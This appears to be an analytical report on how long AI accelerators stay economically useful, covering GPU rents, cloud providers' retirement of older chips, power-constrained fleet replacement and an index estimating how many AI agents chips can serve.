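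The cluster could still earn enough to pay for its electricity. At US prices, the V100s used about 20 cents of electricity per million tokens on the large model, compared with about one cent for the H100s. Together AI, which sells access to such models, charged 88 cents per million. Adding the price of the GPUs, spread over three years of constant use, brings the cost to 26 cents, and adding the rest of the cluster brings it to about 35 cents. This comparison leaves out staff and buildings and assumes customers will keep paying 88 cents for an old model. An operator might still do better to give the space and power to newer chips.

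The year of operation also adds a little to the sparse evidence on how older chips fail. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. One failure among 128 GPUs is a failure rate of less than 1% a year. But the team had stress-tested the chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones, so the rate for all V100s of that age is probably higher.

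### Shortage and glut

If the H100's one-year rent had fallen by 28% a year from its early-2023 level, it would have been about $1 an hour in October 2026. The actual rent was almost three times that. (The comparison is rough, because rents in 2023 also reflected a shortage.)

The $1 figure applies only if customers can turn to new chips, and in 2026 they often could not. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new projects. AI laboratories also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. With so few chips available, the rent depended on how much customers would pay rather than go without. SemiAnalysis believes AI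 tools often return five to ten times their cost, in which case many customers could afford to pay more.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya blames a lack of electricity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. A company that lacks the electricity to run a new chip cannot use it to replace a rented one, no matter how much performance the new chip offers for its price.

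Some lessors seem to expect high rents to last for years. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported that in October 2026 a cloud company in eastern China asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease. That was only 3.4% less than the 87,000 yuan quoted for a one-year lease in the northwest. A 3.4% discount implies that rents are expected to fall by less than 2% a year. If they fell by 28% a year, the average rent over five years would be about 42% below the first year's. However, nobody had yet signed the five-year lease, and US export limits make H100s unusually hard to replace in China.

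Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, expects rents to go into "freefall" if the supply of GPUs ever exceeds demand. He compares the boom to the one around 2000, when telecommunications companies laid more fibre than anyone needed and prices collapsed. Running an installed chip for another hour costs its owner little more than electricity and upkeep. An owner with idle chips will therefore accept any rent above that cost, and competitors have to match it. In the invented example, running costs were about 46 cents an hour, so rents in a glut could fall well below the $1 that price-performance implies. Rents would then reflect, all at once, the obsolescence that the shortage had hidden.

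A shortage or a glut affects who can afford to use the existing chips, but it doesn't immediately change how much computing those chips can do. When the rent rises by 60%, a laboratory with a fixed budget can rent 37.5% fewer H100s. If the rent fell from $2.74 to $1, the same laboratory could rent 2.7 times as many and run more AI researchers, even though the world's working stock had not grown. Over a longer period, low rents would also discourage cloud companies from ordering new chips, which would slow the growth of the working stock.

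## The retirement of the K80, P100 and V100 by cloud providers

The rent and resale price of an old chip show what it is worth, but not whether its owner still runs it. Cloud companies have to warn customers before they stop renting out a type of chip, and these warnings provide some evidence of whether old chips are still in use. Microsoft Azure has withdrawn machines built on Nvidia's K80, P100 and V100, which are all older than the A100 and H100. Google Cloud has withdrawn its K80 and P100 machines.

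### Seven to ten years after launch

| Chip | Launch | Last day on Azure | Age | Last day on Google Cloud | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 6 September 2023 | 9 years | 1 May 2024 | 10 years |
| P100 | 2016 | 6 September 2023 | 7 years | 15 September 2026 | 10 years |
| V100 | 2017 | 30 September 2025, for one series of machines | 8 years | None announced by September 2026 | – |

*Each age is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be off by several months.*

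The Azure dates come from Microsoft's *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* for the K80 and *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* for the P100. (A virtual machine is a server, or part of one, that a customer rents.) Microsoft had first planned to withdraw both chips a year earlier. It postponed the K80's date after hearing from customers. According to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support*, customers could not use a P100 there after 15 September 2026.

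Both companies installed these chips some time after Nvidia launched them, so the ages in the table are longer than the chips' time in service there. Azure's first K80 machines date from 2016, so it offered them for about seven years. AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017) reported that Google began a public test of the K80 in February 2017 and of the P100 on 21 September 2017. Google therefore rented out K80s for a little over seven years and P100s for six days less than nine years.

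The V100 has no single end date on Azure. Microsoft let customers in eight regions keep their V100 machines until dates between February and June 2026, though its Chinese site gives June 2027 for one of those regions. The withdrawal covers only the NCv3 series. A second series, NDv2, has eight V100s in each machine, and CloudPrice's *Standard_ND40rs_v2* still listed it for rent in eight regions in April 2026. At the time, Microsoft was recommending NDv2 to some customers whose machines were about to be withdrawn.

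Google isn't retiring its chips in order of age either. In September 2026, Google Cloud's list of planned shutdowns did not include the V100, but it did include the T4, a smaller chip from 2018 that customers will lose in August 2027. *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models*, a notice from the Taiwanese cloud company TWSC, announced that the company would phase out both chips from the end of August 2026.

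Old chips can keep customers for reasons that have little to do with speed. In its guide for customers leaving the K80, Microsoft explains that many wanted the lowest price per hour, even though newer chips did more work per dollar. Some ran a service that had to be available all day but received few requests, so a faster chip would mostly have sat idle. Others were students learning to program GPUs.

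### Withdrawal dates and service lives

A withdrawal date shows when the last customers had to stop using a chip, but most of the chips may have been removed earlier. If a cloud company installed 10,000 P100s, removed 9,000 after five years and kept the other 1,000 for nine, the withdrawal date would suggest a service life of nine years, but the average would be 5.4 years. Microsoft and Google have not published how many K80s, P100s or V100s they had at any date, so nobody outside the companies can calculate this average.

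The chips may also continue working elsewhere, and a chip that changes owners still counts toward the world's working stock. The notices do not cover resale or use inside the company. The 128 used V100s that Cao and colleagues bought in May 2024 had left their first owners at least 16 months before Azure first withdrew V100s, and they then ran language models for another year.

GPUs in Jean Zay, a French scientific supercomputer, do intensive computing for five to six years and are busy 85 to 94% of that time, according to Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. Staff then move them to lighter duties for several more years. To spread the emissions from manufacturing, Léobet and colleagues assume a total life of ten years. A count of working chips would include such a GPU for all ten years, even though the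 GPU would do less research in the last four.

Google has kept some of its own chips busy for longer than that intensive period. Amin Vahdat, who is responsible for AI infrastructure there, said in an October 2025 interview in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were at 100% utilization. He added that users would all prefer the latest generation but "they'll take whatever they can get". TPUs of that age belong to the second and third generations, from 2017 and 2018.

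Vahdat's statement is good evidence that a seven-year-old accelerator can still be worth running, but weaker evidence about how long accelerators usually last, because it covers only the chips still in service. If Google had scrapped nine out of ten of its early TPUs, the remaining tenth could still be fully used.

Another reason to expect shorter lives for the H100 than for these older chips is that the early generations were small, so removing them would have freed little electricity for new chips. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a complete system of Ironwood chips, the 2025 generation, has 123 times the rated power of a complete TPU v2 system, so Google would have to shut down 123 of the old systems to power one new one.

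Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, outside China by October 2025. Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s use 10,299 megawatt-hours a year, including their processors, storage and cooling, or about 0.81 kilowatts per chip on average. At that rate, 4 million Hopper chips need about 3.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Companies that are short of power will want to free up that electricity, which wasn't a concern when they retired the K80.

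### The end of software support for Volta

A chip also becomes harder to use when its maker stops writing software for it. Programs for Nvidia GPUs depend on CUDA, a set of tools and libraries that Nvidia updates regularly. In the notes for version 12.9, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, Nvidia announced that the next major version would no longer support three old generations, including Pascal (the P100) and Volta (the V100). CUDA 13 dropped support for them in August 2025.

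After the change, a V100 can still run existing programs, and programmers can still build new ones for it with CUDA 12. But the software that AI laboratories use is gradually moving off CUDA 12. PyTorch is the most widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Its developers explain in *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* that supporting Volta prevented them from updating one of Nvidia's libraries, so they kept Volta support only in the edition built on the older CUDA 12.6. According to NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices*, Nvidia removed the V100 from the newest branch of its paid business software in May 2026 but continued to support it on an older branch.

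An AI laboratory's engineers need time to make a new model run on an old chip. That time may be worthwhile for 100,000 V100s but not for 500, so a chip becomes less useful as other owners retire theirs. Support from the manufacturer also affects when cloud companies withdraw a chip. Google Cloud's notice for the K80 begins with Nvidia's June 2022 announcement that it would end support for the chip.

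### When to switch off a working chip

An owner should retire a working chip when its earnings no longer cover its electricity, its upkeep and the profit that a new chip would make from the same power and floor space. If power is the scarce resource, the rule is to retire the chip when:

rent − running cost < power used × profit of a new chip per kilowatt

The new chip's profit has to be net of its purchase price, because the owner has not bought it yet. If the data center has spare power and space, or if there are no new chips to buy, the right-hand side is zero. The owner then keeps the old chip until the end of its economic life, when its rent no longer covers its running cost.

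Vantage's *ND40rs v2* lists Azure's machine with eight V100s at $22.03 an hour, or $4.07 at the spot price, the discounted rate for customers who accept that Azure may interrupt their work. If the machine draws 3 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses 30 cents of electricity an hour. Even at the spot price, it brings in $3.77 an hour more than its electricity costs, so an owner with spare power should keep it running.

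Suppose the owner has no spare power and could replace the machine with H100s, which Microsoft recommends to customers leaving the V100. An H100 recently rented for about $2.74 an hour and uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at Jean Zay's average power. Spreading a purchase price of $32,000 over five years adds 73 cents an hour in expenses. That leaves an hourly profit of $1.93, or $2.38 for each kilowatt used. H100s using the V100 machine's 3 kilowatts would make a profit of about $7.15 an hour.

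| V100 machine rented at | Income after electricity | Profit from H100s using the same power | Decision with spare power | Decision without spare power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot price, $4.07 | $3.77 | $7.15 | Keep | Replace |
| List price, $22.03 | $21.73 | $7.15 | Keep | Keep |

*US dollars per hour. The V100 prices are from May 2025 and the H100 rent is from October 2026. The calculation leaves out staff, interest and the rest of the H100 server, which makes replacement look somewhat better than it is.*

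The decision to retire the machine depends on how many customers still pay the list price. If they rent it for at least a fifth of the time and spot customers take the remaining hours, it earns more than the H100s would. But the list price is $2.75 per V100, about the same as the rent of a much faster H100, so probably only customers who find it hard to move their programs will pay it. As they leave, the machine's average income falls toward the spot price, which gives the owner a reason to retire it even though it still works and covers its electricity bill.

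### A fleet with a fixed supply of power

The same reasoning applies to a whole data center. Suppose it has a fixed supply of electricity and uses all of it, so the operator can install new chips only by removing old ones. The operator replaces an equal share of the fleet, measured by power, each year and keeps every chip for L years. Chips of every age from zero to L then use equal amounts of power.

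If computing per watt improves at a continuous rate u, a chip of age *a* does e^(−u × a) times as much computing per watt as the newest chip. The average over all ages is:

fleet's computing per watt ÷ newest chip's = (1 − e^(−u × L)) ÷ (u × L)

If efficiency improves by 40% a year, u = ln 1.4, or about 0.34. A fleet with three-year lives then has 0.63 times the efficiency of the newest chip, and one with six-year lives has 0.43 times. The three-year fleet therefore does 47% more computing with the same electricity. If the six-year fleet could run 100,000 AI researchers, the three-year fleet could run about 147,000.

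Google's chips have improved at about this rate. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that peak computing per watt rose by a factor of 29.3 between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025, or 53% a year. However, they count 16-bit operations for TPU v2 and 8-bit operations for Ironwood, which can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Counting 16-bit operations for both chips gives a factor of about 14.7, or 40% a year. *CEO-DC* (2025) gives a lower rate, citing research that found the energy efficiency of GPUs for inference doubles every three years, or 26% a year.

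| Yearly gain in computing per watt | Basis | 3-year life | 6-year life | Extra computing with 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | GPU inference, doubling every three years | 0.72 | 0.54 | 33% |
| 40% | TPUs, 16-bit operations | 0.63 | 0.43 | 47% |
| 53% | TPUs, including the change to 8-bit operations | 0.57 | 0.36 | 56% |

*The two middle columns give the fleet's average computing per watt as a fraction of the newest chip's.*

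An operator that replaces its chips every three years installs new ones in a third of its power capacity each year, compared with a sixth for an operator that replaces them every six years. If computing per watt improves by 40% a year, the first operator gets 47% more computing from twice as many installations, so each chip it buys contributes 27% less to the total. Faster turnover makes sense when electricity is harder to get than chips, but it wastes chips when they are scarcer.

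Both fleets still grow at 40% a year in the long run, because each replacement chip has the latest efficiency. As in a fleet limited by chips, the service life changes the size of the stock but not its long-run growth rate. With a fixed supply of power, the six-year fleet is almost 14 months behind the three-year fleet, whereas the three-year fleet was 25 days behind the six-year fleet when power was plentiful and chip output grew 2.5-fold a year.

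Chips do not improve at a steady rate, so a fixed replacement schedule is a poor choice. Computing per watt rose by 6% from TPU v4 in 2021 to TPU v5p in 2023, then by a factor of 2.8 to Ironwood, or 5.6 with 8-bit operations. An operator with limited power would have gained almost nothing by replacing TPU v4 with TPU v5p, but a great deal by waiting two more years for Ironwood.

Nikolaou, Gabbay and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on ordinary servers in *An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency*. Using 11 models released from 2010 onward, they scored every possible 12-year replacement plan by the work it delivered relative to its cost and carbon emissions. The best plan used four models for one, two, four and five years, and scored 19% higher than the best plan with a fixed replacement interval. An operator could expect a smaller gain in practice, because choosing the best plan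 required knowing in 2010 which servers would come out later.

A similar trade-off applies to carbon emissions, with the emissions from making a new chip taking the place of its price. For running one large language model, *ReGate* (2025) finds that emissions are lowest when the operator replaces its chips every four years. *CEO-DC* cites a recommendation to replace GPUs every two years. The best interval depends on the source of electricity. On France's low-carbon grid, equipment manufacturing accounts for almost half of the emissions of Jean Zay's H100 section, which favours keeping chips for longer. The withdrawals by Microsoft and Google suggest that at least some chips stay in service far longer than these recommended intervals.

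### Chips or electricity

Retiring old chips can reduce or increase AI research labor, depending on which resource is scarce. For example, a data center might have old chips that use 1,000 kilowatts and provide 1,000 units of computing, and receive new chips that need 250 kilowatts and provide another 1,000 units.

| | Operator removes no old chips | Operator removes 250 kilowatts of old chips |
|---|---|---|
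| 250 kilowatts of spare power | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| No spare power | 1,000 | 1,750 |

*Units of computing in service after the delivery.*

With spare power, the operator loses 250 units by switching off 250 kilowatts of working old chips. Without it, the operator gains 750 units, because the new chips would otherwise sit unused. If each unit runs one AI researcher, the number of researchers changes by the same amounts.

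The evidence suggests that power and new chips have both been scarce. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues wrote that performance per watt had become a more important measure than performance per dollar of total cost, because electricity for new data centers was hard to get. Vahdat listed power first among the things holding Google back, followed by land, permits and "lots of things in the supply chain". But the memory shortage that SemiAnalysis described in spring 2026 also limited the supply of new servers. AI laboratories were renewing contracts on H100s at the time, which a laboratory does when it can't get enough new chips or can't find a data center with the power to run them.

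High rents for old chips do not show whether chips are scarce or power and buildings are. An H100 that is already running comes with a power connection, so its rent rises in either case. Stocks of unused equipment would be better evidence. Chips in warehouses would point to a shortage of power or buildings, while data centers with empty racks and unused electricity would point to a shortage of chips. The large cloud companies do not publish either number.

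Google's continued use of old TPUs suggests that an operator can't freely shift electricity from old chips to new ones. A TPU v2 does about a fifteenth as much computing per watt as an Ironwood chip, even on 16-bit operations. If power were Google's only constraint, it could do far more computing by replacing all its old chips, yet in 2025 it was still running chips of about that age at full use. It may not have had enough new chips. The old buildings may also be unsuitable, because the TPU v2 is air-cooled and every later training TPU needs liquid cooling. Google would have to rebuild the cooling system before installing newer chips, and the site would do no computing in the meantime.

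Newer designs reduce that interruption. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables. Since TPU v4, optical switches have connected the racks, so Google can use each rack of 64 chips as soon as it is ready. An operator that can replace one rack at a time loses less computing during an upgrade and has less reason to postpone it.

Most operators are still adding power, so the world's fleet lies between the two cases. If chip output grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves by 40%, the electricity for new chips must grow by about 79% a year. At these rates, in a fleet whose chips last six years, chips more than three years old provide only 6% of the computing but use 15% of the power. If the supply of power stopped growing, operators could replace all of these chips with new ones using the same electricity, which would raise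 total computing by about 17%. This would require about three months of chip output. Without new chips to install, removing the old ones would reduce total computing by 6%.

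## Epoch AI's inference index: how many AI agents old and new chips can run

The percentages above measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which leave out a chip's memory and its links to other chips. But chips that run a language model spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, so chips that supply 6% of a fleet's peak computing power may run more or fewer than 6% of its AI researchers.

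### One request on eight H100s

Suppose an AI agent has been working on a program for several hours, and its session is 262,000 tokens long. The agent runs on a server with eight H100s. Its model has 70 billion parameters and the same design as Meta's Llama, although the real Llama can't handle such a long text. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 70 gigabytes of memory. The server also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token in the session so that it doesn't have to process the tokens again. The cache takes up about 43 gigabytes per agent.

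The agent has just tested its program and sends the model 1,000 tokens of test results. The server can process these tokens together, which takes about 830 trillion operations, or 52 milliseconds at the chips' peak rate. Reading the model and the cache from memory takes only four milliseconds. Arithmetic is therefore the bottleneck at this stage, as Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, also explains.

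The model then writes its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips must reread the whole model and the agent's cache, a total of 113 gigabytes. This takes 4.2 milliseconds, but the calculation takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time. A chip with twice the peak rate and the same memory would not write the reply any faster.

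Operators reduce this idle time by serving several agents together, since the chips can then read the model once and produce a token for each agent. But each agent needs its own cache, and after loading the model the server has 570 gigabytes left, enough for 13 agents. Each gets about 43 tokens a second. If every agent needs at least 60 tokens a second, the server can run only eight, because reading more caches would take too long.

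| Server | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | Memory | Memory speed | Agents at 20 tokens per second or more | Agents at 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 H100e | 640 GB | 26.8 TB/s | 13 | 8 |
| 8 H200s | 8 H100e | 1,128 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 24 | 13 |

*Calculated from the chips' published specifications for the invented model. Real servers run fewer agents, because they never reach these speeds in full.*

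The H100 and H200 each count as one H100e because they differ only in memory. Yet the H200 server can run 60 to 85% more agents than the H100 server. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, gives a similar advantage of up to 1.9 times for the H200 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

No single chip can hold a large model, so several chips have to share it and exchange partial results many times for every token. A slow link between them leaves them all idle. The eight H100s in a server have fast links to each other but much slower ones to other servers. Llama's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory when stored in 16-bit numbers, according to Wing. It fits on eight H200s, but an operator with H100s has to compress it or split it between servers.

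An operator that runs out of memory for caches can move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis describes. This frees space while an agent waits for a test to finish, but the server has to fetch the cache back before the agent can continue.

### How the index scores a chip

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests of this kind a chip can serve at once. Li (2026) introduced it on 9 November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, as an alternative to comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its ability to calculate with low-precision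 numbers.

| Chip | Generation | Index score | Peak 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | 1 | 1 |
| GB300 | Blackwell Ultra | 8 | about 2.5 |
| VR200 | Vera Rubin | about 18 | – |

*Both measures are relative to the H200. The VR200's score is 2.2 times the GB300's.*

An H100 should score below an H200, because it has less memory.

The GB300's score is surprisingly high given its individual specifications. It has about twice the H200's memory, 1.7 times its memory speed and 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. The rest of its advantage probably comes from two other features. The GB300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which take up half as much space as 8-bit ones. Fast links also connect 72 GB300s in one rack, compared with eight H200s in a server. The 72 chips can share one copy of a model, which leaves more of each chip's memory for caches.

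Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that in earlier generations of chips, arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory size and speed took about four years to double. If that trend had continued, comparing chips by peak arithmetic speed would understate how well old chips run agents relative to new ones. For the H200 and the newer GB300, the same comparison overstates how well the H200 runs them.

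### Growth of 4.6 times and 2.6 times

On 18 November 2026, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many agents all the AI chips sold so far could run. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6.

In the equation for researcher-equivalents, the 2.6 is growth in the stock K. The remaining factor, 4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77, is growth in w, the work that a unit of computing power does. It rose because the new chips could run more agents per H100-equivalent. A forecaster who counts H100-equivalents and holds w constant misses this growth. The 4.6 already includes it, so a forecaster who starts from that figure should not add it again.

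The two growth factors also show how much of each total was new. For every 100 units of agent capacity sold by mid-2025, buyers added 360 over the next year. The older chips therefore provided 100 ÷ 460, or 22%, of the capacity in mid-2026, but 38% of the peak arithmetic:

| Measure | Growth in one year | Share of chips more than a year old | Time to regain that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6 times | 38% | 6 months |
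| Agent capacity | 4.6 times | 22% | 2 months |

*The last column assumes that every chip more than a year old leaves service and that the total keeps growing at the rate in the second column.*

Per unit of arithmetic, the chips sold during that year could run 2.25 times as many agents as the older ones. Most of the change came from Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips, which, according to iXBT, provided about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 provided 14% of the agent capacity. The remaining 13% came from all other chips, including Nvidia's Hopper generation, which had made up 77% of the company's installed computing power at the end of 2024.

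The growth in memory bandwidth makes the estimate more plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, to 70 million terabytes per second. That is much closer to 4.6 than to 2.6, which is expected if memory bandwidth limits how many agents a chip can run. The check is only partly independent, because both estimates depend on knowing how many chips of each model were sold.

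The growth of 4.6 times is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so newly added capacity was growing more slowly than total capacity. Epoch AI therefore expects a slowdown. The move from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied a chip's capacity by eight, but the move from the GB300 to the VR200 multiplies it by only about 2.2.

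If output measured in agents grew steadily by 3.3-fold a year, a fleet whose chips last six years could run about 2.8% (1 ÷ 3.3³) more agents than one whose chips last three. The shorter service life would put the fleet about eight days behind. Measured in peak arithmetic, which grows 2.5-fold a year, the difference was 6%, or 25 days. Service life matters less for agent counts because older chips can run so few agents.

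The 90% interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type the designers sold, but not about the assumptions behind the index. The index leaves out how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently the chip runs a particular model. When Epoch AI checked the index against real results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the GB300 achieved about half of the calculated throughput. If all chips fell short by the same proportion, the growth factor would still be 4.6. If the GB300 fell further short than older chips, the true growth was slower.

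### A mixed fleet of H200s and GB300s

Suppose that a laboratory has 60 H200s and 40 GB300s. One unit is the arithmetic, or the agent capacity, of one H200:

| Part of the fleet | Peak arithmetic | Agent capacity | Agent capacity if a GB300 scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 H200s | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 GB300s | 100 | 320 | 160 |
| Total | 160 | 380 | 220 |
| Share of the H200s | 37.5% | 16% | 27% |

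*The last column halves the GB300's score, as if only that chip fell short of the index in practice.*

If the laboratory retired all its H200s, it would lose 37.5% of its arithmetic capacity but only 16% of the agents it can run. If electricity is scarce and the H200s use more than 16% of the laboratory's electricity, the case for replacing them is stronger under the index than under the H100-equivalent. The case is weaker if the GB300 achieves only half its score, because the H200s then run 27% of the agents.

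The stock needs the same correction when its chips come from several vintages. Instead of multiplying the total computing power by one value of w, an analyst can multiply each vintage by its own and add up the results:

R = s × (K₁ × w₁ + K₂ × w₂ + …) ÷ h

K₁ is the computing power of the first vintage, and w₁ is the work that each unit of it does. In the example, w is 1 for the H200s and 3.2 for the GB300s, because a GB300 runs eight times as many agents as an H200 with 2.5 times the computing power. In this formula, w₁ stays the same when a better chip appears. If the laboratory adds 40 VR200s, its agent capacity rises from 380 to about 1,080, and the H200s' share falls from 16% to under 6%, although they run as many agents as before.

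### Relative and absolute obsolescence

The H200s in this example have undergone relative obsolescence, which means that they account for a smaller share of the fleet's output but still produce as much as before. Under absolute obsolescence, a chip can run fewer agents than it used to, even though it works as well as when it was new. Only absolute obsolescence reduces the amount of AI labor that existing chips can supply.

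A larger model can cause it by taking up memory that the chips would otherwise use for caches. If n chips share a model of size W, and each chip has memory M, then:

memory left for agents, per chip = M − W ÷ n

A server with eight H200s has to store an eighth of the model on each chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has to store only a seventy-second of it on each, so the size of the model makes much less difference:

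| Size of the model | Memory left per H200 | Memory left per GB300 | GB300 ÷ H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | 116 GB | 285 GB | 2.5 |
| 600 GB | 66 GB | 280 GB | 4.2 |
| 1,000 GB | 16 GB | 274 GB | 17 |

*This calculation ignores memory speed and arithmetic.*

If each agent still needs a cache of 43 gigabytes, the H200 server can run 21 agents on the smallest model, 12 on the middle one and only two on the largest. The server's computing power is the same in all three cases, so a count in H100-equivalents would not show this drop. An even larger model would not fit in the server. Limited memory is also why the V100s in Cao and colleagues' second-hand cluster did much worse on a large language model than on a small one.

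Nvidia's own comparisons show a similar pattern. On AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, Nvidia reports that the GB300 processed up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. With Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, it processed up to 80 times as many. Memory size may explain much of the difference between the two models. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits in the H200 server's 1,128 gigabytes, but Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 and does not.

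These are the largest gaps Nvidia found, and the company has an interest in persuading customers to replace old chips. But even if the true gaps are much smaller, an H200 can be a reasonable chip for one model and a poor one for the next.

A change in number format can have a similar effect. Halving the length of the numbers generally doubles how many operations a chip can do per second, as Baseten notes, provided the chip has circuits for the shorter format. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, but an H100 cannot. If a laboratory releases its new model in 4-bit numbers, an H100 can store them compactly but has to convert them to a longer format before calculating. The conversion takes time, and the arithmetic is no faster than it would be with numbers stored in the longer format.

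In both cases the operator can keep running the old model with no change in the chip's output. Absolute obsolescence depends on what customers or researchers want to run, so it can happen suddenly when a laboratory switches to a new model.

### Better software on the same chips

Software can partly reverse these losses. If engineers store each number in the 1,000-gigabyte model with half as many bits, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The memory left for agents on each H200 then rises from 16 to about 79 gigabytes, almost five times as much, while each GB300 gains less than 3%. This is one of the few software improvements that help old chips more than new ones. It works only if the lost precision doesn't make the model noticeably worse at research.

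Most improvements help old and new chips more equally, and recent measurements suggest that the gains can be substantial. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the November 2026 round of an industry benchmark, Nvidia's systems ran 20 to 85% faster than before on unchanged hardware, depending on the model, and AMD's ran about 20% faster. Hardwareluxx links some of this progress to AI coding agents, which can now tune the low-level programs that run on the chips.

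The benchmark measures training, which depends more on arithmetic speed than writing a reply one token at a time does. The results therefore don't show how many more agents an H100 can run than it could a year ago. If software improvements did let an H100 run agents 20 to 85% faster, and the amount of work per agent stayed the same, an operator could retire between 17 and 46% of its H100s and still run as many agents.

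New chips may gain more from better software, because programmers have had less time to learn how to use them. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for Hopper might not make full use of Blackwell. In the Kimi K3 check, the GB300 reached only half its calculated throughput, which is consistent with this. If software closed that gap, the GB300's output would double, and old chips' share would fall even though their own output stayed the same.

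### Different speeds and workloads

The index is based on a single workload, and other workloads can produce very different comparisons. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the analysis company Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can run while giving each at least 20 or 60 tokens a second. Nvidia reports that in this benchmark, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. In the index, a GB300 can run eight times as many agents as an H200, and its advantage per megawatt should be smaller than that because it uses more electricity.

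The choice of speed can affect the comparison even more. Nvidia claims up to 30 times as much output per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens a second, whereas the difference between the chips in the index is only 2.2 times. An older system can serve few agents at that speed. But an AI researcher that works overnight on a long experiment may not need 160 tokens a second, and older chips compare much better at lower speeds.

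Session length also affects how many agents the chips can run. In the first example, each agent's cache took up 43 gigabytes after 262,000 tokens. After 10,000 tokens it would take up only 1.6 gigabytes, so many more agents would fit on the same chips. The operator could then use more of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and the chips' share of the agents would move closer to their share of the H100-equivalents. The index is therefore a better guide to agents that work for hours on a large body of code than to chatbots that answer short questions.

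### Work for the old chips

A laboratory can also give its old chips different work. Besides running agents, AI research requires experiments, such as training small models to test an idea, and these often depend more on arithmetic. Suppose that the laboratory with 60 H200s and 40 GB300s needs 60 units of arithmetic for experiments:

| Chips used for experiments | Chips left to run agents | Agent capacity |
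|---|---|---|
| 60 H200s | 40 GB300s | 320 |
| 24 GB300s | 60 H200s and 16 GB300s | 188 |
| 24 GB300s, after retiring the H200s | 16 GB300s | 128 |

The laboratory should run the experiments on the H200s, which are relatively better at arithmetic. If it retires them, it has to move the experiments to GB300s, and its agent capacity falls from 320 to 128, a loss of 60%. This is far more than the 16% that the H200s contributed when every chip ran agents. (The example assumes that experiments run equally well on either chip for the same amount of peak arithmetic. Large training runs also need memory and fast links, so the real loss would probably be smaller.)

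Old chips can also run smaller models. The H200 server could run 21 agents with the 200-gigabyte model or two with the 1,000-gigabyte one. The larger model is better for research only if each of its agents does more than ten times as much useful work. That may be true for tasks the smaller model can't do, such as designing a difficult experiment, but it's unlikely for sorting results or running routine tests.

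### Agents and researcher-equivalents

The index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once, not how many researchers it can replace. An agent that spends half its time waiting for a program to run needs the chip only for the other half, so two such agents can share the capacity for one request if the operator moves each agent's cache elsewhere while it waits. But a human researcher may do as much as several agents, or may still have to check everything the agents produce.

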